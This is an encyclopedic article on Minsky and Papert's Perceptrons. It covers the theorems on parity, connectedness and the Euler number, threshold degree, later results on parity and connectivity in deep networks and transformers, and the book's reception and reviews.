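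- L₁ + R₂ > θ and L₂ + R₁ > θ for the connected figures
- L₁ + R₁ ≤ θ and L₂ + R₂ ≤ θ for the others.

Adding the first two inequalities gives L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂ > 2θ. Adding the other two shows that the same sum is at most 2θ, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on learning and holds for any number of functions and any weights. It works like the proof for XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

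A diameter-limited perceptron can't even recognize a figure that consists of exactly one active point. If adding a point on the left of a blank retina raises the total enough for the machine to accept the figure, adding it to a retina with one point far away on the right raises the total by the same amount, so the machine also accepts a figure with two points. A perceptron of order 2 can do this task because it can compare distant points.

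### Connectedness when each function sees a few points

Limiting the number of points instead of the diameter makes connectedness harder to analyze. Minsky and Papert used a figure of horizontal rows in which every other row is completely filled, and the rows in between may have any of their squares active. The figure is connected exactly when each row in between has at least one active square, which bridges the filled rows on either side.

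Suppose there are three optional rows of four squares. The figure is connected if the rows contain 4, 1 and 1 active squares, but not if they contain 3, 3 and 0. In both cases, the optional rows have six active squares, six pairs of active squares in the same row and nine pairs in different rows. If a machine of order 2 is averaged over all rearrangements of the rows and of the squares within each row, its total depends only on these three counts, so the averaged machine must give both figures the same answer.

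For the general case, take m optional rows of 4m² squares each. Let t run from 0 to 2m, and put (t − 1)² active squares in the first row, (t − 3)² in the second, (t − 5)² in the third, and so on. When t is odd, exactly one row is empty, and when t is even, none is. The figure therefore switches between connected and unconnected 2m times. For a machine of order k, the total is a polynomial of degree at most k in the numbers of active squares, and so of degree at most 2k in t. Therefore, k is at least m. The retina needs about 8m³ squares, so the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the cube root of the retina's size.

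Minsky and Papert obtained better bounds by reducing parity to connectedness. In their construction, two wires run side by side past a series of switches, then return to the start. Each switch either lets the wires run straight on or makes them swap places. The wires form two separate loops if the number of swaps is even, because each joins up with itself, and a single loop if the number is odd, because each joins up with the other. A perceptron that recognized connectedness could therefore determine whether the number of swaps was odd.

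Suppose now that only the points at the switches can change. If each of the machine's functions examines at most k points, each depends on at most k switches. A switch may change several points, but they change together and count as one. The machine therefore computes the parity of the switches with order at most k, and by the parity theorem, k is at least the number of switches.

The wires must cross without touching, which is impossible in a flat picture. If opposite edges of the retina are neighbors, as in Rosenblatt's simulations, the wires can go around. Minsky and Papert found an order of at least a twelfth of the number of points for a long, narrow wraparound retina. On a wraparound retina of 100 by 100 points, according to *Perceptrons*, some functions have to look at many hundreds of points each.

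For a flat retina, the 1967 paper reported in a late addition that the order of connectedness grows at least like the square root of the number of points. Mycielski (1972), in *Book Reviews*, states the book's result in the same form: on a retina of n by n points, the order is at least some constant times n. He called the proof "quite delicate" and noted that nobody knew whether the order might grow as fast as n². On the Mark I, where n was 20 and an association unit could have 30 inputs, the parity theorem rules out parity, but the connectedness theorem does not rule out connectedness unless the constant is well above 1.

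The result about connectedness doesn't depend on parity being hard. Vilfan (1972), in *The Complexity of Finite Functions*, a thesis from Minsky and Papert's university, studied perceptrons that do their arithmetic in a finite number system. When the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, adding up the points gives the parity, so parity has order 1. Vilfan proved that connectedness still has no fixed order in any finite number system.

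### What perceptrons of low order can do

The book also contains positive results, some of which surprised Minsky and Papert. The table lists properties and, for each one, a number of points per function that is enough to compute it on a retina of any size.

| Property | Points per function |
|---|---|
| area above a fixed size | 1 |
| area exactly M, or between two limits | 2 |
| a single convex figure | 3 |
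| a solid rectangle parallel to the grid | 3 |
| the outline of a hollow square | 3 |
| the outline of a complete circle | 4 |

To test whether the area is exactly M, the total can be a parabola that rises above the threshold only at s = M. The circle test uses the fact that three points determine a circle. Each function checks whether three points are active and a fourth point on the same circle is inactive. If any function detects this pattern, the machine outputs no.

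A topological property stays the same when a figure is stretched or bent. The book's main theorem about such properties involves the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. A perceptron can compute it by counting the active squares, subtracting the number of pairs of active neighbors, and adding the number of fully active two-by-two blocks. For a ring of eight squares around an empty one, this gives 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, the correct value for one piece with one hole. Each function the perceptron uses depends on at most four squares, all close together.

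A perceptron can therefore recognize connectedness if the figures are guaranteed to have no holes, since the Euler number is then just the number of pieces. Doroudi, in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, notes that this result is much less well known than the negative one. Without the guarantee, the sum can't distinguish a single square from a ring with a separate square beside it, because both have an Euler number of 1.

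Michael Paterson proved that the Euler number is the only information about topology available to perceptrons of limited order. As Mycielski states the theorem, such a machine can test only whether the Euler number lies in one of a limited number of ranges. Vilfan found that a similar limit applies to programs that can do more than compute a weighted sum. Even if a program is given the number of times every possible pattern of k by k squares occurs in a picture, and can do any calculation with these counts, it can determine only those topological properties that depend on the Euler number.

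Minsky and Papert warned against reading too much into a low order. On a 20 by 20 retina, the convexity test needs 19,800 functions, one for every pair of points with a midpoint on the grid, while the Mark I had 512 association units. One wrong point can also change the test's answer.

Combining two easy properties can also produce a very hard one. Divide the retina into regions A, B and C of equal size. "More active points in A than in C" has order 1, and so does "more active points in B than in C". Minsky and Papert proved in their and/or theorem that requiring both conditions gives a property with no fixed order as the retina grows. *The AND/OR theorem for perceptrons* later proved an extension to combinations of more than two properties. By contrast, the exclusive-or of two properties of order 1 has order at most 2, because the machine can multiply the two weighted sums and check the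 sign of the product.

### Programs that follow the outline

Minsky and Papert compared these results with what a step-by-step program needs. A program can compute parity by going through the points one by one and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even.

Their program for connectedness is almost as economical. It scans the retina column by column until it meets the figure, then continues scanning. Each time it then enters the figure from an empty square, it follows the boundary from there. If it reaches a square that comes earlier in the scan, the boundary belongs to a piece it has already found, and it resumes scanning. If it returns to its starting point without meeting an earlier square, it has found a new piece, and the figure is not connected.

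The program needs to store only two positions, one for the scan and one for the walk along the boundary. On a retina of 128 by 128 points, a position takes 14 binary digits, so the program needs about 28 digits of working memory. This doesn't include the picture itself, which the program can read at any time. It examines each boundary point at most three times and every other point at most once. The program assumes that the figure has reasonably regular boundaries and doesn't touch the edge of the retina.

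A perceptron computes all its functions at once, including many that are irrelevant to the picture, while in the program each result determines which part of the picture the program checks next. The comparison favors serial computation for this task, but it doesn't show that programs are better than neural networks in general. A person wrote the boundary-following program, and it learned nothing. The theorems also don't apply to Rosenblatt's networks with loops, which can carry a result from one step to the next, as the program does.

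### The place of exclusive-or in the book

Rosenblatt and Hawkins had both described the perceptron's trouble with XOR in 1961, although many summaries list it among the main problems that Minsky and Papert identified. One such summary is Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, a library exhibit on the book. In the 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert introduced the two-input case as a "simple, almost trivial example". They used the complement of XOR, which is true when both inputs are the same. They gave the usual proof by inequalities in a few lines, then a second proof by averaging, because that method also works for larger problems.

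The parity theorem goes much further than XOR. It shows that on a retina of n points, no perceptron can compute parity if each of its functions examines fewer than n points. One extra unit solves the problem on two points, but on 400 points that unit has to be connected to the whole retina, so someone who knows only the XOR example could reasonably underestimate the difficulty.

### Whether people do any better

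One reply to these theorems is that people are also bad at parity and connectedness. The book's cover shows two tangled spirals, and it is hard to see which is a single connected line. According to *Hiding Figures*, an essay on a personal website, Minsky and Papert chose the image to show that even people have trouble judging connectedness and settle the question by tracing the line. People also can't see at a glance whether a page has 51 or 52 dots. Earl Hunt, a psychologist who reviewed the book, pointed out that people find even XOR hard to learn in concept-learning experiments.

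This is a good reply if perceptrons are supposed to model what people see at a glance, since a model of human vision should fail where people fail. It doesn't help if perceptrons are supposed to model all of perception or serve as general pattern recognizers. Given time, people solve both problems by counting the dots and following the line with a finger or their eyes, much as the serial programs do. A perceptron can't do this because it makes one decision from one weighted sum. *Perceptrons* also suggests that an animal needs more than the summing of nerve signals to recognize connectedness.

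The failures of perceptrons and people don't match very well in any case. In the figures with three bars, a person can easily see which bar is separate, but a diameter-limited perceptron can't get all four figures right. A perceptron can also do easily what a person finds harder. Suppose one drawing is a single spiral line and the other is two spiral lines wound together, all with loose ends. Neither drawing has a hole, so a perceptron whose functions each depend on four neighboring points can tell them apart immediately from the Euler number, while a person has to trace the lines. The spirals look like a counterexample to Doroudi's suggestion that, because perceptrons are so simple, people may be able to detect anything a perceptron can without moving their eyes.

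### Order as threshold degree

Mathematicians and computer scientists still study order, mostly under the name "threshold degree". The threshold degree of a yes-or-no function is the lowest degree of a polynomial that is positive for every yes case and negative for every no case. A mask is a product of inputs, so a weighted sum of masks with at most k points each is a polynomial of degree at most k, and the two definitions are equivalent.

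Sherstov and Wu (2019), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0*, date the formal study of threshold degree to Minsky and Papert's book. Sherstov and Wu consider circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, in which a gate can have any number of inputs. The optional rows in the connectedness proof form a two-layer circuit of this kind, in which an OR gate for each row checks for an active square and an AND gate combines the rows. Three decades later, Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio showed that Minsky and Papert's bound for this circuit, the cube root of the number of inputs, was close to the best possible for two layers. For circuits with k layers and n inputs, Sherstov and Wu constructed examples whose threshold degree is roughly n^((k − 1)/(k + 1)). This is n^(1/3) for two layers and n^(1/2) for three, and it approaches n as the number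 of layers grows.

A low threshold degree is useful for learning. If a function has degree d, a program can treat every mask of up to d points as an input and look for a single set of weights, as a perceptron of order d does. When Sherstov and Wu wrote, the fastest known method for learning large two-layer formulas relied on this idea. They showed that it is not an efficient way to learn circuits with more layers.

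*The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* (2009) describes the averaging argument as essentially the only method available for forty years. It introduces new techniques for the problem behind the and/or theorem, in which two properties of order 1 must both hold. Researchers are still working on that problem. *UPPᶜᶜ is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) uses a bound on the degree of such combinations to study two parties who each know half of an input and need to be right only slightly more often than by guessing. It can be hard for them to determine whether the answers to two questions are both yes, even if each question is easy on its own.

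Anthony (2026) proved in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that, for a large even number n of inputs, almost every yes-or-no function has threshold degree, and therefore order, exactly n/2, as James Aspnes and colleagues had conjectured in 1991. For odd n, it is one of the two whole numbers nearest n/2. A property chosen at random is therefore almost certainly beyond any perceptron whose functions each examine fewer than about half the points of a large retina. Parity has order n, the highest possible. But the properties that people want a machine to recognize are not random. Convexity, for example, has order at most 3 on a retina of any size.

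The proof of the parity theorem generalizes, and *Perceptrons* already contained part of the generalization. If a property depends only on the number of active inputs, its threshold degree is the number of times the answer changes as that number rises from 0 to n. The answer changes n times for parity and twice for "exactly M points". *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) applies this count to attention heads, the components of a language model that select which parts of the text to combine. In the paper's simplified model, computing such a property takes at least as many heads as changes in the answer.

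## The book's judgement on multilayer networks, and how it has fared

The theorems in *Perceptrons* concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion on networks with more layers, in the last chapter (pages 231 and 232), where they reply to an imagined reader who asks whether they have considered them. Quotewise, a quotation website, reproduces part of the reply. They had looked for another interesting class of multilayer machine related to the perceptron, "by thinking or by studying the literature", and had not found one. They did not doubt that multilayer networks could compute difficult things, since threshold units alone are enough to build a universal computer. But that fact doesn't provide a theory of such networks, just as knowing that a computer consists of switches isn't enough to program it.

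### The "sterile" passage

A longer extract on Quotewise gives three considerations that Minsky and Papert recommended to students. The first is that networks with loops raise all the questions of automata theory, the study of abstract machines. With enough units, such a network can imitate any digital computer with limited memory, so a theory of these networks would have to be a theory of computers.

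Minsky and Papert next argued that if a network has no loops and every layer has a limited order, the whole network can compute only properties of finite order, meaning an order that stays bounded however large the retina is. This is correct for a fixed number of layers, but the limit rises very quickly as the network gets deeper. If each unit has at most k inputs, a unit in the second layer depends on at most k² points, and a unit in layer L on at most kᴸ. Parity on a 400-point retina has order 400, yet copies of the XOR network with one hidden unit can compute it, even though no unit in that network has more than three inputs. The copies combine the points in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, reaching a single answer after nine rounds. This takes 399 copies, or 798 threshold units.

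Minsky and Papert wrote that if the only restriction on a multilayer network is the absence of loops, "the monster of vacuous generality once more raises its head". They had made the same objection to perceptrons whose partial functions are unrestricted. They could have limited the number of units or layers instead of the order, as later theorists did when they studied circuits of threshold units.

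Minsky and Papert listed the perceptron's attractions, including its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as an example of parallel computation, and saw no reason to think that the many-layered version would share them. They still considered it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They suggested that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why nobody had found an interesting learning theorem for multilayer machines. Rosenblatt's convergence proof for his random two-layer procedure fell short of such a theorem because it gave no useful estimate of the training time.

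O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the judgement the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. His announcement quotes it without the words that invite readers to reject it. Minsky and Papert presented their judgement as a guess, and they did not write that multilayer networks could never learn. But a student choosing a subject in 1969 would hardly have felt encouraged to work on an extension that two leading researchers expected to be sterile.

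### What they told their sponsors about Gamba machines

Minsky and Papert (1971) returned to multilayer networks in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, while explaining how a whole can depend on its parts. They listed schemes for combining evidence, from a single wire connected to the output, through vetoes and majority votes, to perceptrons. The last scheme was the Gamba perceptron, named after the Italian physicist Augusto Gamba. Its threshold units feed another threshold unit, which makes it a network with one layer of hidden units. Minsky and Papert wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about what it can compute, and that they believed it "can do little more than can a low order perceptron".

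The belief about Gamba machines appeared in an official report on sponsored work, Minsky and Papert's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972). ARPA and the National Science Foundation paid for the work, and the ONR monitored the ARPA contract. The report was issued as an MIT memo dated January 1, 1972, and Minsky and Papert described it as identical to pages 129 to 224 of the 1971 progress report of Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT. Minsky's online copy is dated December 11, 1971, and he noted that he had corrected a few misprints and awkward expressions.

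If the belief is about order, it contradicts results in Minsky and Papert's own book. By the and/or theorem, the property "more active points in A than in C, and more in B than in C" has no fixed order. Yet a Gamba machine can compute it with only two hidden units, one for each comparison, and an output unit that requires both. A Gamba machine with one hidden unit per retina point can also compute parity. Minsky and Papert may have meant something looser, since they explained that such machines could not handle relations between relations "to any significant extent". They also conceded that they did not understand the machines well mathematically, and took this as a sign of how undeveloped the theory of computation was.

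### The evidence behind the pessimism

In the introduction to *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines, with generally disappointing results. They wrote that the machines usually did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems became harder, and that making them larger or running them longer usually helped little. When a machine succeeded, they suspected that a small part of the network was responsible.

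This description fits what Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group found. But Minsky and Papert called most writing on perceptrons scientifically worthless and usually declined to name the works they criticized, so readers cannot easily check the description. It is also weak evidence about training several layers, because many of these machines had only one adjustable layer. Minsky and Papert either missed Amari's 1967 paper on gradient learning or did not consider it interesting. Their pessimism was reasonable for methods that used all-or-none units, but it gave little basis for predicting what smooth units would do.

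### The 1986 experiments

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams tested backpropagation on the problems that *Perceptrons* had made famous. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times. One run used a single hidden unit, with the inputs also connected directly to the output, and reached a solution after 558 passes through the four cases. The trained network had weights of −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output. The constants added to each unit's weighted sum were 2.2 for the hidden unit and 6.3 for the output.

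| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.90 | 6.3 − 8.5 = −2.2 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 0.01 | 6.3 − 4.2 − 0.1 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0.00 | 6.3 − 8.4 = −2.1 | 0.11 |

The outputs are close to the training targets, which were 0.1 and 0.9 because an S-shaped unit can reach 0 or 1 only with infinite weights. The hidden unit responds when both inputs are off, whereas in the hand-designed network it responded when both were on. Training produced a different solution from the one a person would probably choose.

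Training on XOR failed in two of the hundreds of runs. Both networks had two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, and both ended up in the same local minimum, where no small change of the weights reduces the error. One of them still gave 0.5 for two of the four cases after 6,587 presentations of each, and more training only made the weights larger. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that networks with more hidden units learned XOR faster, needing about 245 presentations of each case with two hidden units and about 120 with 32.

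Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs and at least as many hidden units as inputs. The networks learned the counting solution described in the previous section, which has a hidden unit for each possible count and output weights of alternating sign. With four inputs, a network learned this after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns.

Rumelhart and colleagues quoted the "sterile" passage and replied that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced". They acknowledged that they could not guarantee that their method would find every solution that exists, but reported that in practice it worked in virtually every case. This refuted the suggestion that nothing interesting would come from training several layers. It did not rebut the older complaint that learning machines deteriorate as problems get harder, because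 eight inputs allow only 256 patterns and the program could show the network all of them.

### Minsky and Papert's reply in 1988

Minsky and Papert replied in the prologue and epilogue of the 1988 expanded edition. They had considered updating the book, but found that little of significance had changed since 1969 and left the theorems as they were. Rumelhart and colleagues had not contradicted any of the theorems, because these concern which weights exist, while backpropagation is a way of finding weights. In an essay from the same year (Daily Papert, *One AI or Many?*), Papert acknowledged that the book had demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural networks.

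Minsky and Papert's main argument in the epilogue was that success on small problems proves little about larger ones. They regarded backpropagation as an efficient form of hill climbing, a method known since the early days of the field that had always worked on easy problems but had usually become impractical on larger ones. They wanted to know how the number of training steps grows with the size of the problem, and they did not think that experiments with a handful of inputs could show this.

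Minsky and Papert had the same worry about the size of the weights, and a 1986 experiment on symmetry shows why. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to recognize whether a row of six inputs reads the same in both directions. It learned to do this with only two hidden units after 1,425 passes through the 64 patterns. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, with opposite signs on the two sides, so the sum from one side could be cancelled only by the mirror-image pattern on the other. With 40 inputs, the same solution needs a largest weight 524,288 times the smallest. In 1971, Minsky and Papert had listed symmetry among the properties of order 2. A perceptron with one fixed function for each pair of opposite points can recognize it with equal weights, but someone has to choose the pairs.

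Minsky and Papert also argued that local minima would become a serious obstacle on larger problems. Rumelhart and colleagues had seen few of them, but Minsky and Papert did not accept this as evidence about networks with many more weights.

Finally, they objected to the idea that one uniform network with one learning rule could do everything. They thought that any single design would work on only a few kinds of problem, and that intelligence required many specialized systems, some of them networks and others symbolic programs, organized in what Minsky called a "society of mind". This was a much broader prediction than the one in 1969, and it did not follow from the theorems.

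Minsky and Papert's objection about training time was right, at least for parity. Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs, looking for the best training settings at each size. Training time grew roughly as 4ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. At that rate, going from two inputs to eight multiplies the time by about 4,000, and going from eight to twenty would multiply it by another 17 million. The two runs from 1986 show a similar increase. XOR took 558 × 4 = 2,232 examples, and four-input parity took 2,825 × 16 = 45,200, about 20 times as many, where 4ⁿ growth would give 16.

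### Parity in deep networks

Modern theory explains why parity remains hard to learn by following the slope of the error. Suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of n inputs, so that there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all input patterns. As a result, the slope calculated for any given network is almost the same whichever subset is correct. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the information in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/2ⁿ. In their experiments with about 30 inputs, training did not progress beyond chance.

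The difficulty here comes from a nearly flat slope that gives no useful direction, not from local minima, even though a small network that solves the problem exists. It is less severe when only a few inputs matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training can learn the parity of k inputs out of n in a number of steps that grows like n raised to a multiple of k, which is practical for three relevant inputs but not for thirty.

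The most famous hard problem in Minsky and Papert's book was the parity of the whole retina, where there is no unknown subset to find. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) showed that whether a network can learn this parity depends on its starting weights. Gradient training learns it efficiently if every starting weight is +1 or −1 at random, but fails if enough random variation is added to those weights.

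Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have related difficulties with parity. They process the whole input through a fixed number of layers. *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proved that weight settings that compute parity on long inputs are isolated, so slight changes to the weights ruin the answer. This helps to explain why transformers trained on short strings often fail on longer ones. The bound on attention heads in the previous section instead limits what a transformer can represent.

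Parity is much easier to learn when the network can write down intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer that computes parity in steps, each combining two earlier values. Without training on these steps, any gradient method of limited numerical precision needs a very large number of updates. If the trainer supplies the right intermediate answers, a single update is enough, because each step involves only two values. 400 inputs have 79,800 possible pairs, compared with 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets.

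In an interview for Web of Stories, Minsky said that a machine needs internal loops to be able to count. The Gamba machine for parity shows that this is wrong for a retina of fixed size, but the claim is closer to the truth for a machine that has to handle inputs of any length. When a transformer writes out a running total and reads it back, it effectively has a loop and works much like the serial program that Minsky and Papert recommended for parity in 1969.

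### Connectedness and depth

Minsky made a stronger claim about connectedness in undated comments posted online under his name. He wrote that even a multilayer network could not recognize it unless the number of layers was comparable to the number of points on the retina, and that getting any benefit from more layers required exponentially more resources. He admitted that he had no decent proof.

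The claim is false. A network can have one unit for each pair of points that indicates whether a path of at most d steps joins them. A path of up to 2d steps exists if some midpoint lies within d steps of both ends. One layer of AND units can check every midpoint, and one layer of OR units can combine the results, so two layers double the path length the network can check. On a retina of 400 points, nine doublings cover paths of up to 512 steps, which is longer than any path needed. With a few more layers for the first step and the final answer, the network has about 20 layers instead of 400. Each doubling takes up to 64 million AND units, but this number grows with the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

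Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved a similar result for transformers. A transformer can determine whether two points of a graph are connected if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A fixed depth is not enough, assuming a standard conjecture about the limits of parallel computation. The first finding also applies to pictures, because a picture is a graph whose neighboring points are linked. The second concerns graphs in general and might not apply to pictures.

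In *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can judge connectedness correctly in graphs where no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. A line winding back and forth across a 20 by 20 retina can be 208 steps long, so five layers would be enough to follow it (3⁵ = 243). The network learned a correct method when most of the training graphs were within its capacity, but when many were beyond it, the network learned a shortcut based on how many links each point has, which often gives the right answer but does not test connectedness. Restricting the training set to graphs within the network's capacity led ordinary transformers to learn the correct method too.

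In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues tested transformers on a task very close to Minsky and Papert's construction with two wires. The transformers had to tell whether a list of links formed one long cycle or two cycles of half the length. Every small part of the list looks the same in both cases. Ordinary training failed as the cycles got longer. The researchers explain this using the globality degree, roughly the smallest number of input symbols that must be considered together to do better than guessing. It is closely related to order, but applies to learning instead of representation. Suitable intermediate steps, such as following the links one at a time, made the task learnable, as they did for parity.

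### Local minima and uniform networks

The prediction about local minima has fared badly. Larger networks turned out to be easier to train in many cases, as Chauvin's experiments with extra hidden units had suggested. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) gives a convergence theorem of the kind Minsky and Papert had thought possible. If a network with one hidden layer is wide enough and no two training examples point in the same or opposite directions, gradient training from random weights reaches zero error on the training examples. But the required number of hidden units grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, far beyond what anyone uses. The proof relies on the weights of such a wide network hardly moving, so the network behaves almost like Rosenblatt's perceptron with its fixed association units. The hidden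 units of practical networks change much more during training, so the theorem explains only part of why they work.

The prediction that uniform networks would not scale failed more completely. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million weights, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The right class was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry in the competition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that the prediction error of transformers fell steadily and predictably as the networks, the training text and the amount of computation grew. In 1969, by contrast, Minsky and Papert had reported that larger machines usually did little better.

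Minsky and Papert could have answered that these networks are less uniform than they look. *Perceptrons* argues that significant learning at a significant rate requires significant prior structure, and the 2012 network had some. It applied the same weights at every position in the image, as their group invariance theorem would suggest for a task where position doesn't matter. However, *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2021) showed that a transformer with much less built-in structure specific to images could do as well or better after training on enough images, so more data had replaced some of the structure that a designer would otherwise have provided.

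In the foreword to a reissue of the book, Bottou (2017) proposed asking what Minsky and Papert had understood that was missing from perceptron research in the 1960s, and thought it was probably missing from deep learning too. The results on parity and connectedness support a narrow version of this claim. Both tasks have short serial solutions that a network can represent, but ordinary training on answers alone often fails to find them. Partly correct features reduce a network's error during training on most recognition tasks, but not on parity. A network can therefore be very good at photographs and language and still need to write out intermediate steps, or use a conventional program, to count reliably.

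## What reviews, textbooks and publication counts show

When *Perceptrons* came out, reviewers could check its theorems but not whether its guess about multilayer networks was right. Allen Newell opened his 1969 review in *Science* with "This is a great book." Later that year Michael Arbib, a professor at Stanford, wrote that readers had widely hailed it as an exciting new chapter in the theory of pattern recognition. Newell's praise is unsurprising, since he co-wrote the Logic Theorist and other symbolic programs. Arbib, however, worked on theories of the brain, and Olazaran lists him among the Americans who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s.

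Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons* for specialists in pattern recognition and learning machines, people who would enjoy it as abstract mathematics, and people interested in the general theory of computation. Jan Mycielski, who reviewed it for the American Mathematical Society in 1972, read it as mathematics. He recalled the great hopes for perceptron learning in pattern recognition and concluded from the theorems that the method was far from universal. But he disagreed with Minsky and Papert's distrust of any single simple mechanism for intelligence. He wrote that nobody had found anything like the laws of thermodynamics that would rule out a large but simply described machine as intelligent as a person. He thought the mathematics of learning and perception might become the most important theory of the century.

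### Block's reply

H. D. Block, the Cornell mathematician who had helped repair the proof of the convergence theorem, answered for Rosenblatt's side in 1970. He thought Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the "final structure". The handhold was what he called the "simple perceptron", a machine with inputs, one layer of neurons and one output. Block did not defend it as a model of the brain, and remarked that no existing perceptron could begin to compete with a mouse. Rosenblatt's group had studied the simple perceptron first, and Block explained that its convergence theorem had encouraged them because it showed that even the simplest adaptive networks could improve, which suggested that more complicated ones might do something interesting. The group's real interest was in networks with several layers, feedback and cross-coupling (connections between units in the same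 layer).

Block also objected to the book's title, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017). He accepted that Minsky and Papert had used the name to honor Rosenblatt, but called the title "seriously misleading to the naive reader", who would expect a book about perceptrons in general. He compared them to a mohel (a man who performs ritual circumcisions) who throws the baby into the furnace and hands the father the foreskin with the words "Here it is; but it will never amount to much." In the same review, he praised their "mathematical virtuosity".

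Block's third point was that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, and according to Block he would have considered it a flaw if a machine did better than people.

Block was right about what Rosenblatt's group had been trying to do, but he gave much less evidence that it would work. He admitted that research on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult, but said the results suggested that such machines might prove capable of rich behavior once mathematicians had the tools to analyze them. The four-layer studies he cited date from 1960 to 1964, so even the newest was six years old. The later items on his list are Rosenblatt's 1967 work on networks with feedback and models by people outside the group, including Stephen Grossberg. Block named no task that a four-layer machine had learned and a simple perceptron could not.

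Of these reviewers, Block said most plainly that the theorems apply only to a single layer. Mycielski stated them for a formula with a single weighted sum, from which a mathematician could infer the same limit. The sentences that later writers quote from Newell and Arbib do not mention layers, and neither does Earl Hunt's remark about people's trouble with exclusive-or (XOR). A reader who knew only the praise could easily have missed the limit.

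### From parity to XOR

Later summaries shortened the main result by dropping its conditions.

| Statement | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| On a retina of n points, no perceptron can compute parity if each association unit examines fewer than n points. | Yes. This is the theorem. |
| A single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR. | Only if the inputs connect directly to the output. |
| Neural networks cannot compute XOR. | No. One hidden unit is enough. |

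In the 1970s, leading figures in symbolic AI could write as if neural networks were no longer a rival. In a 1976 paper on the foundations of their approach, Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that the ability to manipulate symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They cited as part of the evidence "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how people or machines might act intelligently, in a passage that Olazaran quotes. This was defensible for problem solving, because nobody had a neural network that could plan or prove theorems. But several groups had already published specific network models of memory and vision.

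The story that *Perceptrons* killed the field was in print by 1981, when *The New Yorker* published Jeremy Bernstein's profile of Minsky. The profile is the earliest example in Olazaran's account of how the controversy closed, though earlier ones may exist. Bernstein wrote that Minsky and Papert had set out in the mid-1960s to kill the perceptron. Minsky told him that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, but "our book put a stop to those". Minsky thought the book had been too good. In his view, it had settled all the easy conjectures and left students nothing to do, so ten years passed without another significant paper.

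Minsky was boasting a little. In 1981 neural networks were still out of favor, so having ended work on them reflected well on him. His figure for the number of papers is hard to reconcile with the book, in which he and Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had worked on such machines. Even 2,000 papers would mean an average of 20 from each group. He and Papert had also left some problems for students, since Vilfan's 1972 thesis at their own university extended their theorems. Minsky's explanation, that papers stopped because the easy problems had been solved, also differs from the later popular one, that people wrongly believed the subject had been proved worthless.

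XOR became the standard illustration after the 1986 revival, probably because the whole problem fits in four lines and a network with one hidden unit can be shown solving it. In a 1988 essay reproduced by Daily Papert, Papert told the history as a version of Snow White. Two sister sciences, one "natural" and one "artificial", get on well until Lord DARPA arrives with research funds. The artificial sister jealously wants the money for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsman sent to kill the natural one with a book. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* retold the story for a wider public and kept the condition that the result applied to a simple one-layer perceptron. Jordan Pollack, reviewing the expanded edition in 1989, complained that the field had taken a small proof about local detectors and a global property as a successful attempt to bury the whole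 idea.

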